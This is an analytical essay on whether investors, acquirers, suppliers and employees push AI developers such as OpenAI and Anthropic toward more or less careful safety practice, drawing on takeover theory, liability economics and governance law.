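# Market and acquisition pressure as a check on the safety conduct of AI developers

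## How buyers, investors and rival employers can press an AI developer

Market and acquisition pressure is the influence that owners, would-be buyers, funders and rival employers have over the companies that build the most capable AI systems. It matters most for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both adopted unusual legal structures because their founders worried about safety, and both have since taken very large sums from investors. Google and Meta also build leading models, but they fund this work largely from their advertising businesses and answer to the shareholders of the whole company.

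Safety conduct is what a developer does to prevent harm from its models. It includes testing models for dangerous abilities, building safeguards against misuse, securing models against theft and staffing the teams that do this work. It also includes disclosing test results and delaying or withholding a release. Nearly all of it takes money or time, so investors have a reason to care about it.

### When pressure becomes a check

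Outside pressure acts as a check on a developer's safety conduct only if someone can observe that conduct, cares about it, and can penalize the developer for it.

Outsiders have trouble observing a developer's safety conduct because most safety work happens inside the company. If managers cut a round of testing short, an engineer may know, but a shareholder usually learns of it only after something has gone wrong, if at all. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the legal scholar Weiss separates two causes of unsafe conduct. Managers may put other aims ahead of safety, which is a problem of conflict, or they may fail to recognise a hazard, which is a problem of competence. Outsiders can threaten managers who have the wrong priorities, but they are less help with honest mistakes, since they usually know less about the product than the people who made it.

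The condition most in doubt is whether buyers, investors and rival employers care about safety. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) describes AI safety as a giant negative externality, meaning a harm that falls largely on people other than the company and its owners. An investor loses money if an accident brings lawsuits, new regulation or departing customers, but doesn't bear the rest of the damage. Many people outside the company would care about the rest, but few of them have any way to make the developer pay for it.

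The same pressure can work for or against safety. A funder can refuse money until a developer improves its security, or until it stops delaying its products.

### Shares, directors and duties

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It normally gives its holder a claim on part of the profits and a vote in electing the board of directors. The board sets the company's priorities and appoints and removes the chief executive, who runs the business day to day. Directors have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to act in the company's best interests.

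In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, "best interests" has come to mean the financial interests of shareholders. McDonnell and Rozenshtein write that when safety conflicts with profit, the prevailing norm is to favour profit. In practice, directors have considerable discretion because courts rarely second-guess their business decisions. Weiss points out that a board can defend spending on safety if it can plausibly claim that this raises the company's long-run value.

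OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The statute does not require directors to put the public purpose first. In a guide to both companies' governance, the blogger jeanne-s (2026) concludes that a board with any plausible reason for its choice is almost certainly safe in court.

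### The channels

A bidder can try to take over a company against its board's wishes by making a tender offer, which is an offer to buy shares directly from shareholders at a stated price. A bidder who acquires enough shares can elect new directors, who can then replace the managers. Economists call the buying and selling of this power the market for corporate control. The threat of a takeover is greatest for managers whose companies would be worth more under different control. American securities rules require a tender offer to stay open for at least twenty business days, so a bid can succeed within a few months. Staggered boards, whose members serve overlapping three-year terms, slow a bidder down. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that they were once a popular defence against hostile takeovers. A tender offer also requires shares that outsiders can readily buy. Anthropic listed its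 shares only in November 2026, and OpenAI has postponed its listing.

In an **agreed sale**, the board negotiates with the buyer and then generally asks shareholders to approve the deal. The process usually takes months. A serious buyer inspects the target's contracts and liabilities beforehand, so it may see more of the company's safety conduct than an ordinary shareholder does. A high enough price can also leave directors of an ordinary corporation little choice but to sell. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter so far exceeded the valuation by the directors' advisers that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation would have had grounds to consider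 more than the price.

**Licence-and-hire deals.** A large company can license a start-up's technology and hire its leading staff without buying the start-up. It needs contracts with the start-up and the people it wants to hire, but it doesn't have to buy the investors' shares, so the deal can close in days. If the start-up's board resists, the people who made the company valuable may leave anyway.

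**Funding rounds.** Until a developer goes public, investors press it mainly when it asks them for more money. They can decline, offer a lower price or attach conditions. According to jeanne-s, the Japanese investment group SoftBank offered OpenAI $30 billion but threatened to cut this to $20 billion unless OpenAI removed a cap on investors' profits. How soon investors can press a developer again depends on how fast it spends. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and was raising another round by early November, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

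Training and running large models takes vast numbers of specialised chips, and some companies that supply this computing power also own stakes in the developers that buy it. Microsoft holds about 27% of OpenAI. The Tech Portal reported that Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at Anthropic's listing price. Anthropic has committed to spend $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business and $111 billion with Google's, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to figures collected by the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

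Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares that carry no votes, but this does not rule out influence over the company. Weiss argues that whoever controls the money, computing power or knowledge a start-up needs can sway its directors informally. Even directors who care only about the public interest may give way if the company would otherwise fail. A supplier can also apply pressure without breaking a contract. Anthropic disclosed that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available computing power, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). It would therefore lose sales almost at once if a supplier delivered late, and harsh terms in the next contract would hurt it for years.

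Weiss finds that large technology companies often invest for strategic reasons, such as early access to new technology and talent or a market for their own products, so the return on their shares may be a poor guide to what they will press for. One of Anthropic's suppliers is also a competitor. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) lists a computing contract with SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models.

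A listed company's share price moves within minutes of news. A fall makes it more expensive to raise money by selling new shares, reduces the value of employees' stock and makes the company cheaper to acquire, though it doesn't remove anyone from office. Traders can react only to what the company discloses or reporters uncover. They may also react against caution. Axios, in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), suggested that Anthropic's duty to balance profit against its public purpose could lead some investors to value its stock less.

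Shareholders of a listed company normally vote once a year on directors and shareholder proposals. Their influence depends on their share of the votes. At Anthropic, the co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust elects most of the board. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) uses the term "mission guardians" for people like these trustees, who are not chosen by investors and may override them for the sake of the company's mission.

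Lawsuits are slower still and can take years. Weiss considers suits over directors' duties a remote risk at start-ups, because Silicon Valley investors fear that turning against the companies they fund would damage their reputations. To sue over a public benefit corporation's purpose, plaintiffs must own at least 2% of its shares or, by the alternative test, $2 million worth. Customers, employees and charities cannot bring such a suit unless they hold that many shares. jeanne-s observes that this leaves enforcement to people with strong financial reasons not to sue.

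**Staff leaving for a rival.** Employees are better placed than any investor to observe safety conduct, and they can act faster. OpenAI's board faced the threat of staff leaving in November 2023, after it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft quickly hired him and his co-founder Greg Brockman to rebuild OpenAI's work inside Microsoft, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein have no doubt that many top researchers would have followed if he had stayed there. Altman returned to OpenAI a week after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted against him, including the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, lost or gave up their seats. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, attributes his return to the combined power of Microsoft, as investor and supplier, and a workforce that OpenAI could not replace.

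Staff can put pressure on a developer within days, but they won't necessarily do so because it is careless about safety. McDonnell and Rozenshtein expect even researchers who worry about AI risk to gravitate towards the places where they can do the most advanced work, and a cautious employer may not be one of them.

### Why the leading developers need outside money

A company that could pay for its computing out of sales would have less to fear from its funders. OpenAI is a long way from that. It was on track to spend $45 billion more than it took in during 2026, and $40 billion more in 2027, according to a report by The Information that CNA carried in *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). OpenAI expects the 2027 shortfall even though it also expects revenue to triple that year, to $105 billion. Its latest quarterly operating loss was $13.5 billion, according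 to a *Financial Times* figure cited in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026).

OpenAI's spending plans have also grown. In February 2026 it gave investors a target of about $600 billion for computing, but a presentation in July put the figure at $856 billion, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Investors have become harder to persuade. Nairametrics reported that OpenAI set out in the autumn to raise at least $30 billion, then lowered its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion amid doubts about whether spending on AI infrastructure could last. Even $20 billion would cover less than six months at the 2026 rate of cash burn. Most of these numbers come from unnamed sources or investor presentations, so they are less certain than a listed company's accounts, but they all suggest that OpenAI will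 have to go back to investors soon.

Anthropic's revenue already covers its current computing bill. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on computing, Tom's Hardware reported. The strain comes from its future commitments. An amended filing of 10 November put its purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. That is more than the roughly $68 billion Anthropic would take in over a year if it kept up its third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. Its customers can also leave at any time, Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

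Anthropic has large cash reserves. According to figures thezvi quotes from the filing, it had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. The November listing and a private share sale alongside it raised another $107.3 billion, of which $26 billion came from six chip and cloud companies, The Tech Portal reported. Anthropic can therefore go longer than OpenAI without asking investors for more money. But it cannot easily afford a long stretch of weak sales, and it would have to weigh any decision to hold back a model against its fixed bills.

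### Where opinion divides

There are three main positions on how this pressure affects safety. The first is that markets discipline developers, because owners and buyers who would lose money in a disaster will punish managers who risk one. The second is that markets weaken developers' safety practices, because investors collect the gains from moving fast while other people bear most of the harm. The third is that developers should be protected from their investors, so that someone with no stake in the profits can refuse to release a dangerous model.

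The disagreement is about four questions of fact. Can anyone take over a leading developer, given who holds the votes and what it would cost? When investors and staff have used their leverage, have they pushed for caution or for speed? What happens to safety work after a larger company buys a developer or hires away its staff? Are developers punished for unsafe conduct through share prices, shareholder votes and lawsuits, or do these mostly reflect other things?

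## The case that market pressure makes developers more careful

People who trust markets to discipline AI developers draw on a general theory about badly run companies, which the legal scholar Henry Manne set out in his 1965 article *Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control*. Manne argued that many mergers happen because control of a company is itself worth money, and people who believe they can run the company better will pay to get it. Economists at the time studied mergers mainly for their effect on competition.

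### How a low share price threatens managers

Suppose poor management has brought a company's shares down to $60, and better managers could make them worth $100. A rival team can offer $75 a share, buy enough shares to take control and replace the managers. Shareholders who sell get $15 a share more than the market price, and the buyers stand to make $25 a share. Reason's *In Defense of the Corporate Coup* describes the same sequence, in which the low share price attracts the competing managers. Managers therefore have a reason to keep their company's share price up, even if no one ever makes a bid.

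Manne offered this as an answer to a problem that Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means had pointed out in 1932. Shareholders own large corporations but don't control them, because most hold too little stock to make supervising the managers worthwhile. McChesney (1999), in *Manne, Mergers, and the Market for Corporate Control*, explains that Manne accepted this as a fact but saw takeovers as the remedy. Small shareholders don't need to watch the managers if potential buyers do. This works only if share prices reflect how well managers perform, a link that Manne called "a fundamental premise" in a passage reprinted in *The Economic Nature of the Firm* (2009).

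In a paper for *The Merger Boom*, the economist Michael Jensen later extended the argument to companies with more cash than profitable uses for it. He argued that their managers tend to spend the surplus on unprofitable growth, and that the threat of a takeover pushes them to return it to shareholders. Applied to AI, this suggests that investors would resist paying for computing capacity that is unlikely to earn its cost, which would slow the race to build larger models.

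The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1981 that managers should not resist tender offers at all. If managers make bids expensive, outsiders have less reason to look for badly run companies. Shareholders then lose protection even at companies that nobody bids for.

Whether takeovers discipline managers is disputed. *Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?*, a review of the empirical research on mergers, finds no meaningful disciplinary benefit from hostile takeovers. A hostile bidder would also struggle to take Anthropic from its founders, because they hold a majority of the ordinary votes. For AI developers, the argument therefore has to rest less on the threat of a hostile buyer and more on what an accident would cost the existing owners.

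### Why owners would want to prevent accidents

McChesney notes that Manne never specified what better management consists of, so it can include better safety work. A developer that has a serious accident may lose customers, staff, insurance cover and government permission to operate, and each loss reduces the profits shareholders can expect. Owners who foresee this will want managers to prevent accidents, and a buyer could profit by acquiring a careless developer and running it more carefully. New owners can also replace managers who mean well but overlook hazards.

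The leading developers have a great deal to lose because investors value them for profits they have not yet made. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the listing could value Anthropic at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. The company had just made its first quarterly operating profit, of close to $1 billion. At that rate it would need about 375 years to earn $1.5 trillion, so investors at that price would be paying almost entirely for growth. An accident that stopped the growth could cost owners far more than any damages awarded to the victims.

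The same reasoning counts against limits on investors' profits. OpenAI's founders capped returns partly to make investors less inclined to put money ahead of the public interest. Weiss argues that a cap can have the opposite effect. Stricter safety standards may lower profits today but protect the company's long-run value, and investors who gain little from a rise in that value have less reason to accept the lower profits.

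According to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that harmful uses of its models could drive away customers, reduce its revenue and expose it to liability. It also acknowledged that misjudging when a model has had enough testing to release could damage its brand and results.

Anthropic already faces some of these costs. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the company disclosed a demand for information from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, and rising costs for insuring its directors and officers. It also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors. That case had nothing to do with dangerous models,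 but it shows that a large legal claim can cost a company's owners money.

Warnings in a prospectus are weak evidence of how managers will behave. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, a specialist in stock market listings, who notes that companies going public commonly disclose long lists of risks. Doing so helps protect them if investors later sue. The warnings also did not deter investors, who reportedly ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

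### Whether safety sells

Developers make a more optimistic version of the argument, in which customers will pay for safety. A careful company wins business because customers trust its models, and its rivals then copy its safeguards to win the business back. Anthropic's leaders have called this a "race to the top".

Some people who write for investors agree. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* traces Anthropic's commercial growth from a start-up that raised its first $124 million to build AI systems people could better understand and control. Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, which is aimed at prospective shareholders and is not neutral, names the company's published safety research, public benefit status and trust as selling points in regulated industries. But it puts coding ahead of these, and credits Claude with 42% to 54% of large companies' AI coding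 work, compared with roughly 21% for OpenAI.

Anthropic has also raised money while holding back a product. In April 2026 it restricted its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations doing cybersecurity work, because of what the model could do. In May it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February, according to Financial Express. Investors were willing to fund a developer that had just withheld a model from most customers. It is harder to tell whether they valued the caution or tolerated it, since sales in that quarter were almost fifteen times those of a year earlier.

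There is some evidence that customers care more about a model's abilities than its developer's reputation for safety. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter of 2026, and thezvi attributes this largely to a period when its models were less useful in practice than its rivals'. If that is right, Anthropic's reputation for safety did not stop customers from taking some of their new business elsewhere.

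Business customers have the most reason to pay for safety that protects them. A bank wants a model that won't leak its records or delete its files, and will choose a supplier accordingly. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that is harder for strangers to use in making a weapon. That protection benefits everyone, including the bank's competitors, whether or not the bank pays for it. The argument that safety sells is therefore more convincing for everyday reliability than for preventing disasters.

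After Anthropic refused to lift limits on how the Pentagon, a large customer, could use its models, the Pentagon labelled the company a national security risk and barred it as a supplier, CNA reported. Anthropic had opposed mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Financial Express. A court ruled largely in Anthropic's favour in August 2026, but in September an appeals court upheld a separate designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic now lists its public positions on safety among the risks to its business.

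The best recent example of one developer raising its rivals' standards is the placement of outside evaluators inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to hosting them in September 2026 and that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. It isn't clear that customers or investors had much influence on these commitments, since a developer may also copy a rival's safeguard to head off regulation. In addition, thezvi reads Anthropic's registration statement to mean that it will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic told investors that it cannot guarantee other developers will adopt similar safeguards.

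### When the harm is larger than the company

Owners' self-interest best discourages risky shortcuts when the company could afford to pay for the accidents they might cause. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion can gain $20 billion by taking a shortcut, perhaps cutting several months of testing to release a model early. The shortcut adds five percentage points to the chance of an accident that does $500 billion of harm, for which the company must pay in full. The owners refuse the shortcut because it adds $25 billion (5% of $500 billion) to their expected losses, which is more than they would gain.

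Now suppose the shortcut adds only one percentage point to the chance of a disaster, but the disaster would do $5 trillion of harm. Society's expected loss is $50 billion. The owners can lose no more than the company's $1 trillion value, because the law generally limits shareholders' losses to what they have invested. Their expected loss is therefore at most 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. That is less than the $20 billion they stand to gain, so they take the shortcut.

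For any harm above $1 trillion, the owners will refuse the shortcut only if it adds more than two percentage points to the chance of disaster. If the disaster would cost $5 trillion, the shortcut is a bad bargain for society once it adds more than 0.4 points.

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), which calls a person or company "judgment proof" if they cannot fully pay what a court finds they owe. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Likewise, an electricity company with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and may spend too little on making it safe.

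Shavell models the second effect. Let *x* be the cost of the care a company takes, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, which falls as care increases, and *L* the harm if an accident happens. The best *x* for society minimises *x + p(x)L*. If the company's assets *y* are smaller than *L*, and its owners care only about average gains and losses, they will minimise *x + p(x)y* instead. An extra dollar spent on care saves them less than it saves society, so they spend too little. Shavell finds that under a rule that makes a company pay for any harm it causes, care rises with assets and falls to zero when assets are low enough.

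This helps the case for market pressure, because a developer becomes more careful as it becomes more valuable. If the company in the example were worth $2 trillion, its owners' expected loss from the possible $5 trillion disaster would be $20 billion, and the shortcut would no longer be worth taking. A start-up with few assets would have much less to lose. This effect weakens, though, if the rewards for cutting corners grow as the company does.

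Some owners would also lose money outside the company. A pension fund that holds shares across the whole economy would lose money on many of its other investments in a $5 trillion disaster. Axios expected most institutional investors to hold the big AI companies as a group, so such owners may be common. These owners have good reason to want more caution than the company's own value would justify. But each has a small share of the votes, and much of the harm would fall on people, and on property that no listed company owns.

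The example overstates market pressure by assuming that the company is certain to pay. If victims won their case only half the time, the owners would expect to lose $12.5 billion from the $500 billion accident, and they would take that shortcut as well.

### Making owners pay for more of the harm

Supporters of market discipline can reply that the law determines how much of the harm owners pay for, and that legislators can change the law. If legislators make developers pay for harm more reliably, investors will demand more caution to protect their own money.

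Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell shows that a negligence rule gives a judgment-proof company, one whose assets can't cover the harm it might cause, a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does, because a company that takes proper care escapes liability.

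Suppose the chance of the $5 trillion disaster is 2% without the shortcut and 3% with it. Under strict liability, the shortcut raises the owners' expected loss by $10 billion, which is 1% of the $1 trillion they could lose, so they take it. Under negligence, if a court would treat the shortcut as careless, taking it exposes them to the full 3% risk, an expected loss of $30 billion, so they refuse it. But the court would have to establish what the company did and what proper care would have been, which is difficult because most safety testing happens in private. A negligence rule also lets a careful developer run the remaining 2% risk without paying for it.

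The European Union has chosen something closer to strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury or property damage without showing that the manufacturer was careless, but they must show that the product was defective. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company that lost business in a widespread AI failure would have to rely on other law.

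Compulsory insurance can make owners pay in advance for harm that exceeds their company's value. Judgment-proof companies have little reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily, because much of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on victims. In Shavell's example, that share is seven-tenths for a person with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability. For the developer in the earlier example, it would be four-fifths of the premium for $5 trillion of cover.

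A law could require the insurance. If insurers could see the shortcut, they would add its expected loss of $50 billion to the premium, and the owners would reject the shortcut. If they could not, the premium would stay the same and the owners would take the shortcut, even in the case of the $500 billion accident, where they had refused it when their own money was at risk. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, confirms that compulsory insurance tends to improve safety when insurers can observe a company's care and to weaken it when they cannot.

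The effect of compulsory insurance therefore depends on what insurers can check. Shavell's 1986 article gives the example of a nuclear plant, where an insurer may easily confirm that the operator has installed a safety device but not how well it trains its staff. An AI insurer could similarly confirm that a developer had run a particular test or passed a security audit, but would find it much harder to tell whether managers had taken a worrying result seriously.

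Nuclear power provides a working model. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American operators must carry private insurance and contribute to a shared fund if one of them has a serious accident. The act also caps what the industry has to pay, so the arrangement does not fully cover the largest accidents.

Insurers are not ready to do the same for AI. Anthropic told investors that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* compares AI risks to cyberattacks, which insurers first covered under ordinary policies, then excluded, and finally insured through a separate market. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law. Some new AI policies cover only a listed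 model used for a declared purpose. Others exclude systems whose workings the customer cannot explain, which may rule out the most capable models.

The insurance exclusions may make developers more careful. A developer that cannot get insurance has to pay for moderate losses itself, and Shavell finds that this gives it more reason to take care if insurers could not have monitored it anyway. The exclusions do nothing for victims whose losses exceed what the developer can pay.

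Manne's theory depends on share prices reflecting how managers perform, so it works better when developers have to reveal more about their safety work. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Its fines are capped at $1 million per violation, which is trivial compared with a shortcut worth $20 billion, so any substantial deterrent would have to come from how customers and investors react to what they learn.

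Disclosure to investors covers only part of what the public might want to know. Thezvi finds that Anthropic's registration statement mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down how much the company would pay for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, proposes that AI companies produce a second prospectus describing the risks to people other than investors. This would help regulators, voters and customers, but it would affect the share price only to the extent that investors expected one of those groups to impose financial costs on the company.

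Shavell also considers extending liability to parties that have money and some control over the company, as courts occasionally do with a parent company. If a law made Amazon and Google share Anthropic's liability, much more money would be at stake, and both companies, which are well-informed suppliers, would have a strong reason to inspect Anthropic's safety work. They might also become reluctant to invest in any AI developer. A simpler rule would bar any company that lacks the assets to pay for the worst accident it could cause. Shavell objects that this would shut out companies able to pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case. A $5 trillion requirement would exclude every independent AI developer.

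Even an ambitious combination of these measures would leave much of the harm uncompensated. Suppose the developer in the example had to buy $1 trillion of insurance on top of its own $1 trillion, and that insurers could see everything it did. The shortcut would then cost its owners $20 billion, just enough to cancel the gain, but victims of the $5 trillion disaster would still have $3 trillion in uncompensated losses. If the shortcut were worth $30 billion, the owners would take it. Once every available dollar is at stake, further changes to the owners' finances can't help. Shavell's remaining remedies are safety regulation, which can forbid the shortcut, and criminal penalties, which threaten managers with prison.

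## The case that market pressure makes developers less careful

Fear of losing money does little to restrain owners once a disaster would cost more than their company is worth. Critics of market pressure also argue that it can make a company careless even when most of its shareholders would prefer caution. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) shows how a takeover could do this.

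Hart and Zingales were answering Milton Friedman, who argued in 1970 that companies should make as much money as they can within the rules and leave good causes to individuals and governments. They agree with him about charity, since shareholders can donate their profits as easily as the company could. They disagree when a company can avoid a harm more cheaply than anyone else can repair it. For example, a supermarket chain can stop selling the high-capacity magazines that killers use in mass shootings, while shareholders who spent the profits from those sales on gun control might achieve much less. An AI developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model is in a similar position, because nobody can easily undo the release.

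### Why shareholders who want caution may still sell

In the model, a company's board chooses between a clean way of operating and a dirty one, which is more profitable but harms outsiders. Suppose the company has one million shares, worth $100 each if the board chooses the clean way and $110 each if it chooses the dirty way. The dirty way adds $10 million to the company's value and does $50 million of harm to outsiders.

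Hart and Zingales assume that many shareholders care about such harm, but that a shareholder takes it into account only when she feels responsible for the decision that causes it, and then only in proportion to the shares she owns. She will pay full price for shares in a company that someone else made careless. She also gets no lasting satisfaction from having prevented harm.

Suppose a shareholder owns 100 shares, one ten-thousandth of the company, and gives harm to others half the weight she gives her own money. Her portion of the $50 million harm is $5,000, which she counts as $2,500. Carelessness would add only $1,000 to the value of her shares, so in a company vote she would choose care. Her vote is very unlikely to decide the result, but that reduces the $1,000 and the $2,500 in the same proportion, so it doesn't change her choice. Any shareholder who gives the harm more than 20% weight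 would vote the same way.

Suppose a bidder who cares only about money offers $105 for every share and promises to buy the shares he is offered whether or not the bid succeeds. He announces that once he has a majority, he will force the remaining shareholders to sell to him at $100. If the shareholder expects the bid to succeed, she should accept, because $105 now is better than $100 later. If she expects it to fail, she should still accept, because she can buy her shares back in the market for $100, so she gains $500 either way.

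The harm hardly affects her decision this time. If her 100 shares have a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome, she values the harm from selling at $2,500 divided by a million, or a quarter of a cent. She gets the $500 either way. She sells, and so do the other shareholders, including those who would have voted against the bidder's plans. The bidder pays $105 million for a company he can make worth $110 million.

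A careful board therefore risks losing the company to a careless bidder, and can protect itself by becoming careless before anyone bids. Hart and Zingales call this tendency amoral drift.

Takeovers don't push companies to be more careful. A wealthy person who wanted to reform a careless company would have to pay its shareholders at least $110 million, and would then own a careful company worth $100 million. She would lose at least $10 million and other people would get the benefit, so everyone who cares about the harm would prefer that someone else take the loss.

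These results depend on how people think about responsibility. Hart and Zingales also consider a shareholder who feels as guilty about harm she fails to stop as about harm she causes. She might bid for a careless company to reform it, but only if she already owned a large part of it. In the example, someone who gives the harm half weight would need to own more than 40%. Shareholders who followed Kant's rule, and acted only as they would want everyone to act, would refuse the careless bidder, because together they would gain $5 million from selling but count the harm as $25 million. Hart and Zingales object that such people would also never shirk at work or overcharge for a used car. They also acknowledge an earlier model by Baron, in which people enjoy doing good and buy careless companies to improve them.

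### Pressure without a hostile bid

Hart and Zingales describe the unrestricted takeover market in their model as "a thing of the past in the United States". Delaware courts have made it very difficult for a bidder to pay the remaining shareholders much less than the original offer. Many companies can also use a poison pill, a defence that dilutes a bidder's stake if it grows beyond a set size. In practice, this forces the bidder to win a shareholder vote first, and shareholders who prefer caution have a reason to vote for it. A hostile bid for Anthropic would fail in any case while its founders control most of the votes.

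Any amoral drift at a leading AI developer must therefore have another source. Hart and Zingales suggest that many boards and fund managers mistakenly believe the law requires them to maximise the share price. This belief should have less influence on the directors of a public benefit corporation, who have a legal duty to balance profit against other aims, but it may still influence the fund managers who vote on behalf of savers. According to Hart and Zingales, institutional investors held 60% of publicly traded shares by 2017, up from 16% when Friedman wrote. A fund may vote for the profitable option without asking its savers what they prefer.

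The need to raise money may matter more. In the model, investors pay full price for a careless company's shares because they don't feel responsible for its conduct. To raise $11 million, the company in the example could sell 100,000 new shares at $110 each if it were careless, but would have to sell 110,000 at $100 if it were careful. Being careful would therefore leave its existing owners with a smaller part of the company, even if every new investor disliked the harm. Hart and Zingales do not make this argument, but it follows from their assumptions. It applies most strongly to developers that often have to raise money from investors, such as OpenAI.

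Hart and Zingales doubt that ethical investors could change this by refusing to buy. If these investors sold their shares in careless companies, less scrupulous investors would buy them at a discount until the price recovered, and the companies would then belong to the people who cared least. Hart and Zingales would rather ethical investors kept their shares and voted. In a later article, *The New Corporate Governance*, they report a dramatic increase in shareholder campaigns on environmental and social issues, including some that may reduce a company's market value. At Anthropic, however, outside shareholders could not win an ordinary vote against the founders.

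The argument also requires carelessness to be profitable. If care made the company more valuable, every shareholder would vote for it and no bidder would gain by abandoning it. People who trust markets to discipline developers believe care often does make a company more valuable. But in the earlier example of a possible $5 trillion disaster, the owners stood to profit from the shortcut.

### Staff and suppliers with a stake in the profits

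*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter of the *Harvard Law Review*'s 2025 survey of AI law, applies Hart and Zingales's idea to companies without many public shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic were private at the time, and both had given their boards unusual protection from investors. The chapter argues that this left the companies exposed to pressure from their employees and suppliers.

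A start-up that builds advanced AI needs scarce researchers and enormous amounts of computing power. It usually can't afford to pay entirely in cash, and banks are reluctant to lend to a business whose prospects are so uncertain, so it pays partly in shares. This changes what its staff and suppliers want from it. An employee who receives only a salary wants a stable employer, because she would gain little from a plan with an even chance of tripling the company's value or destroying it, and she might lose her job. If she also holds shares, the same plan raises their expected value by half. Skilled AI researchers also have less reason than most people to worry about losing their jobs, because they can easily find new ones.

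The chapter calls these people and companies "superstakeholders". Like shareholders, they want profits, but they can also cripple the company by withdrawing their labor or computing power. Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its access to servers.

Staff can have a lot of money at stake. In February 2024 the venture capital firm Thrive Capital bought shares from OpenAI employees at a company valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Employees had few chances to sell, so they could lose a fortune if a board decision scared off the next buyer. The chapter suggests that fear of such a loss helped unite staff against the board in November 2023, but acknowledges that its account is speculative.

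Companies that supply AI developers also answer to shareholders. Samsung lost more than $120 billion in market value as investors worried that it was falling behind in AI, and Microsoft's share price fell when news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Altman. A developer that protects its board from its own shareholders can therefore still come under pressure from the shareholders of a supplier such as Microsoft.

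It is less clear that owning shares makes staff careless. A venture capital fund can accept the failure of most of its investments if one or two earn very large returns. An employee with most of her wealth in one company can't spread her risk like that, and may be more anxious than the fund to avoid an accident that would make her shares worthless. She would still have little financial reason to worry about harm that exceeds the company's value.

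Anthropic's system for giving votes to staff partly addresses the problem. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, employees hold a special class of shares that carry votes on certain matters but no claim on profits. The company allots these votes almost entirely according to how many ordinary shares each employee has pledged to charity, so the employees with the most votes have promised to give away a lot of their stock. Other staff can still exert just as much pressure by threatening to leave.

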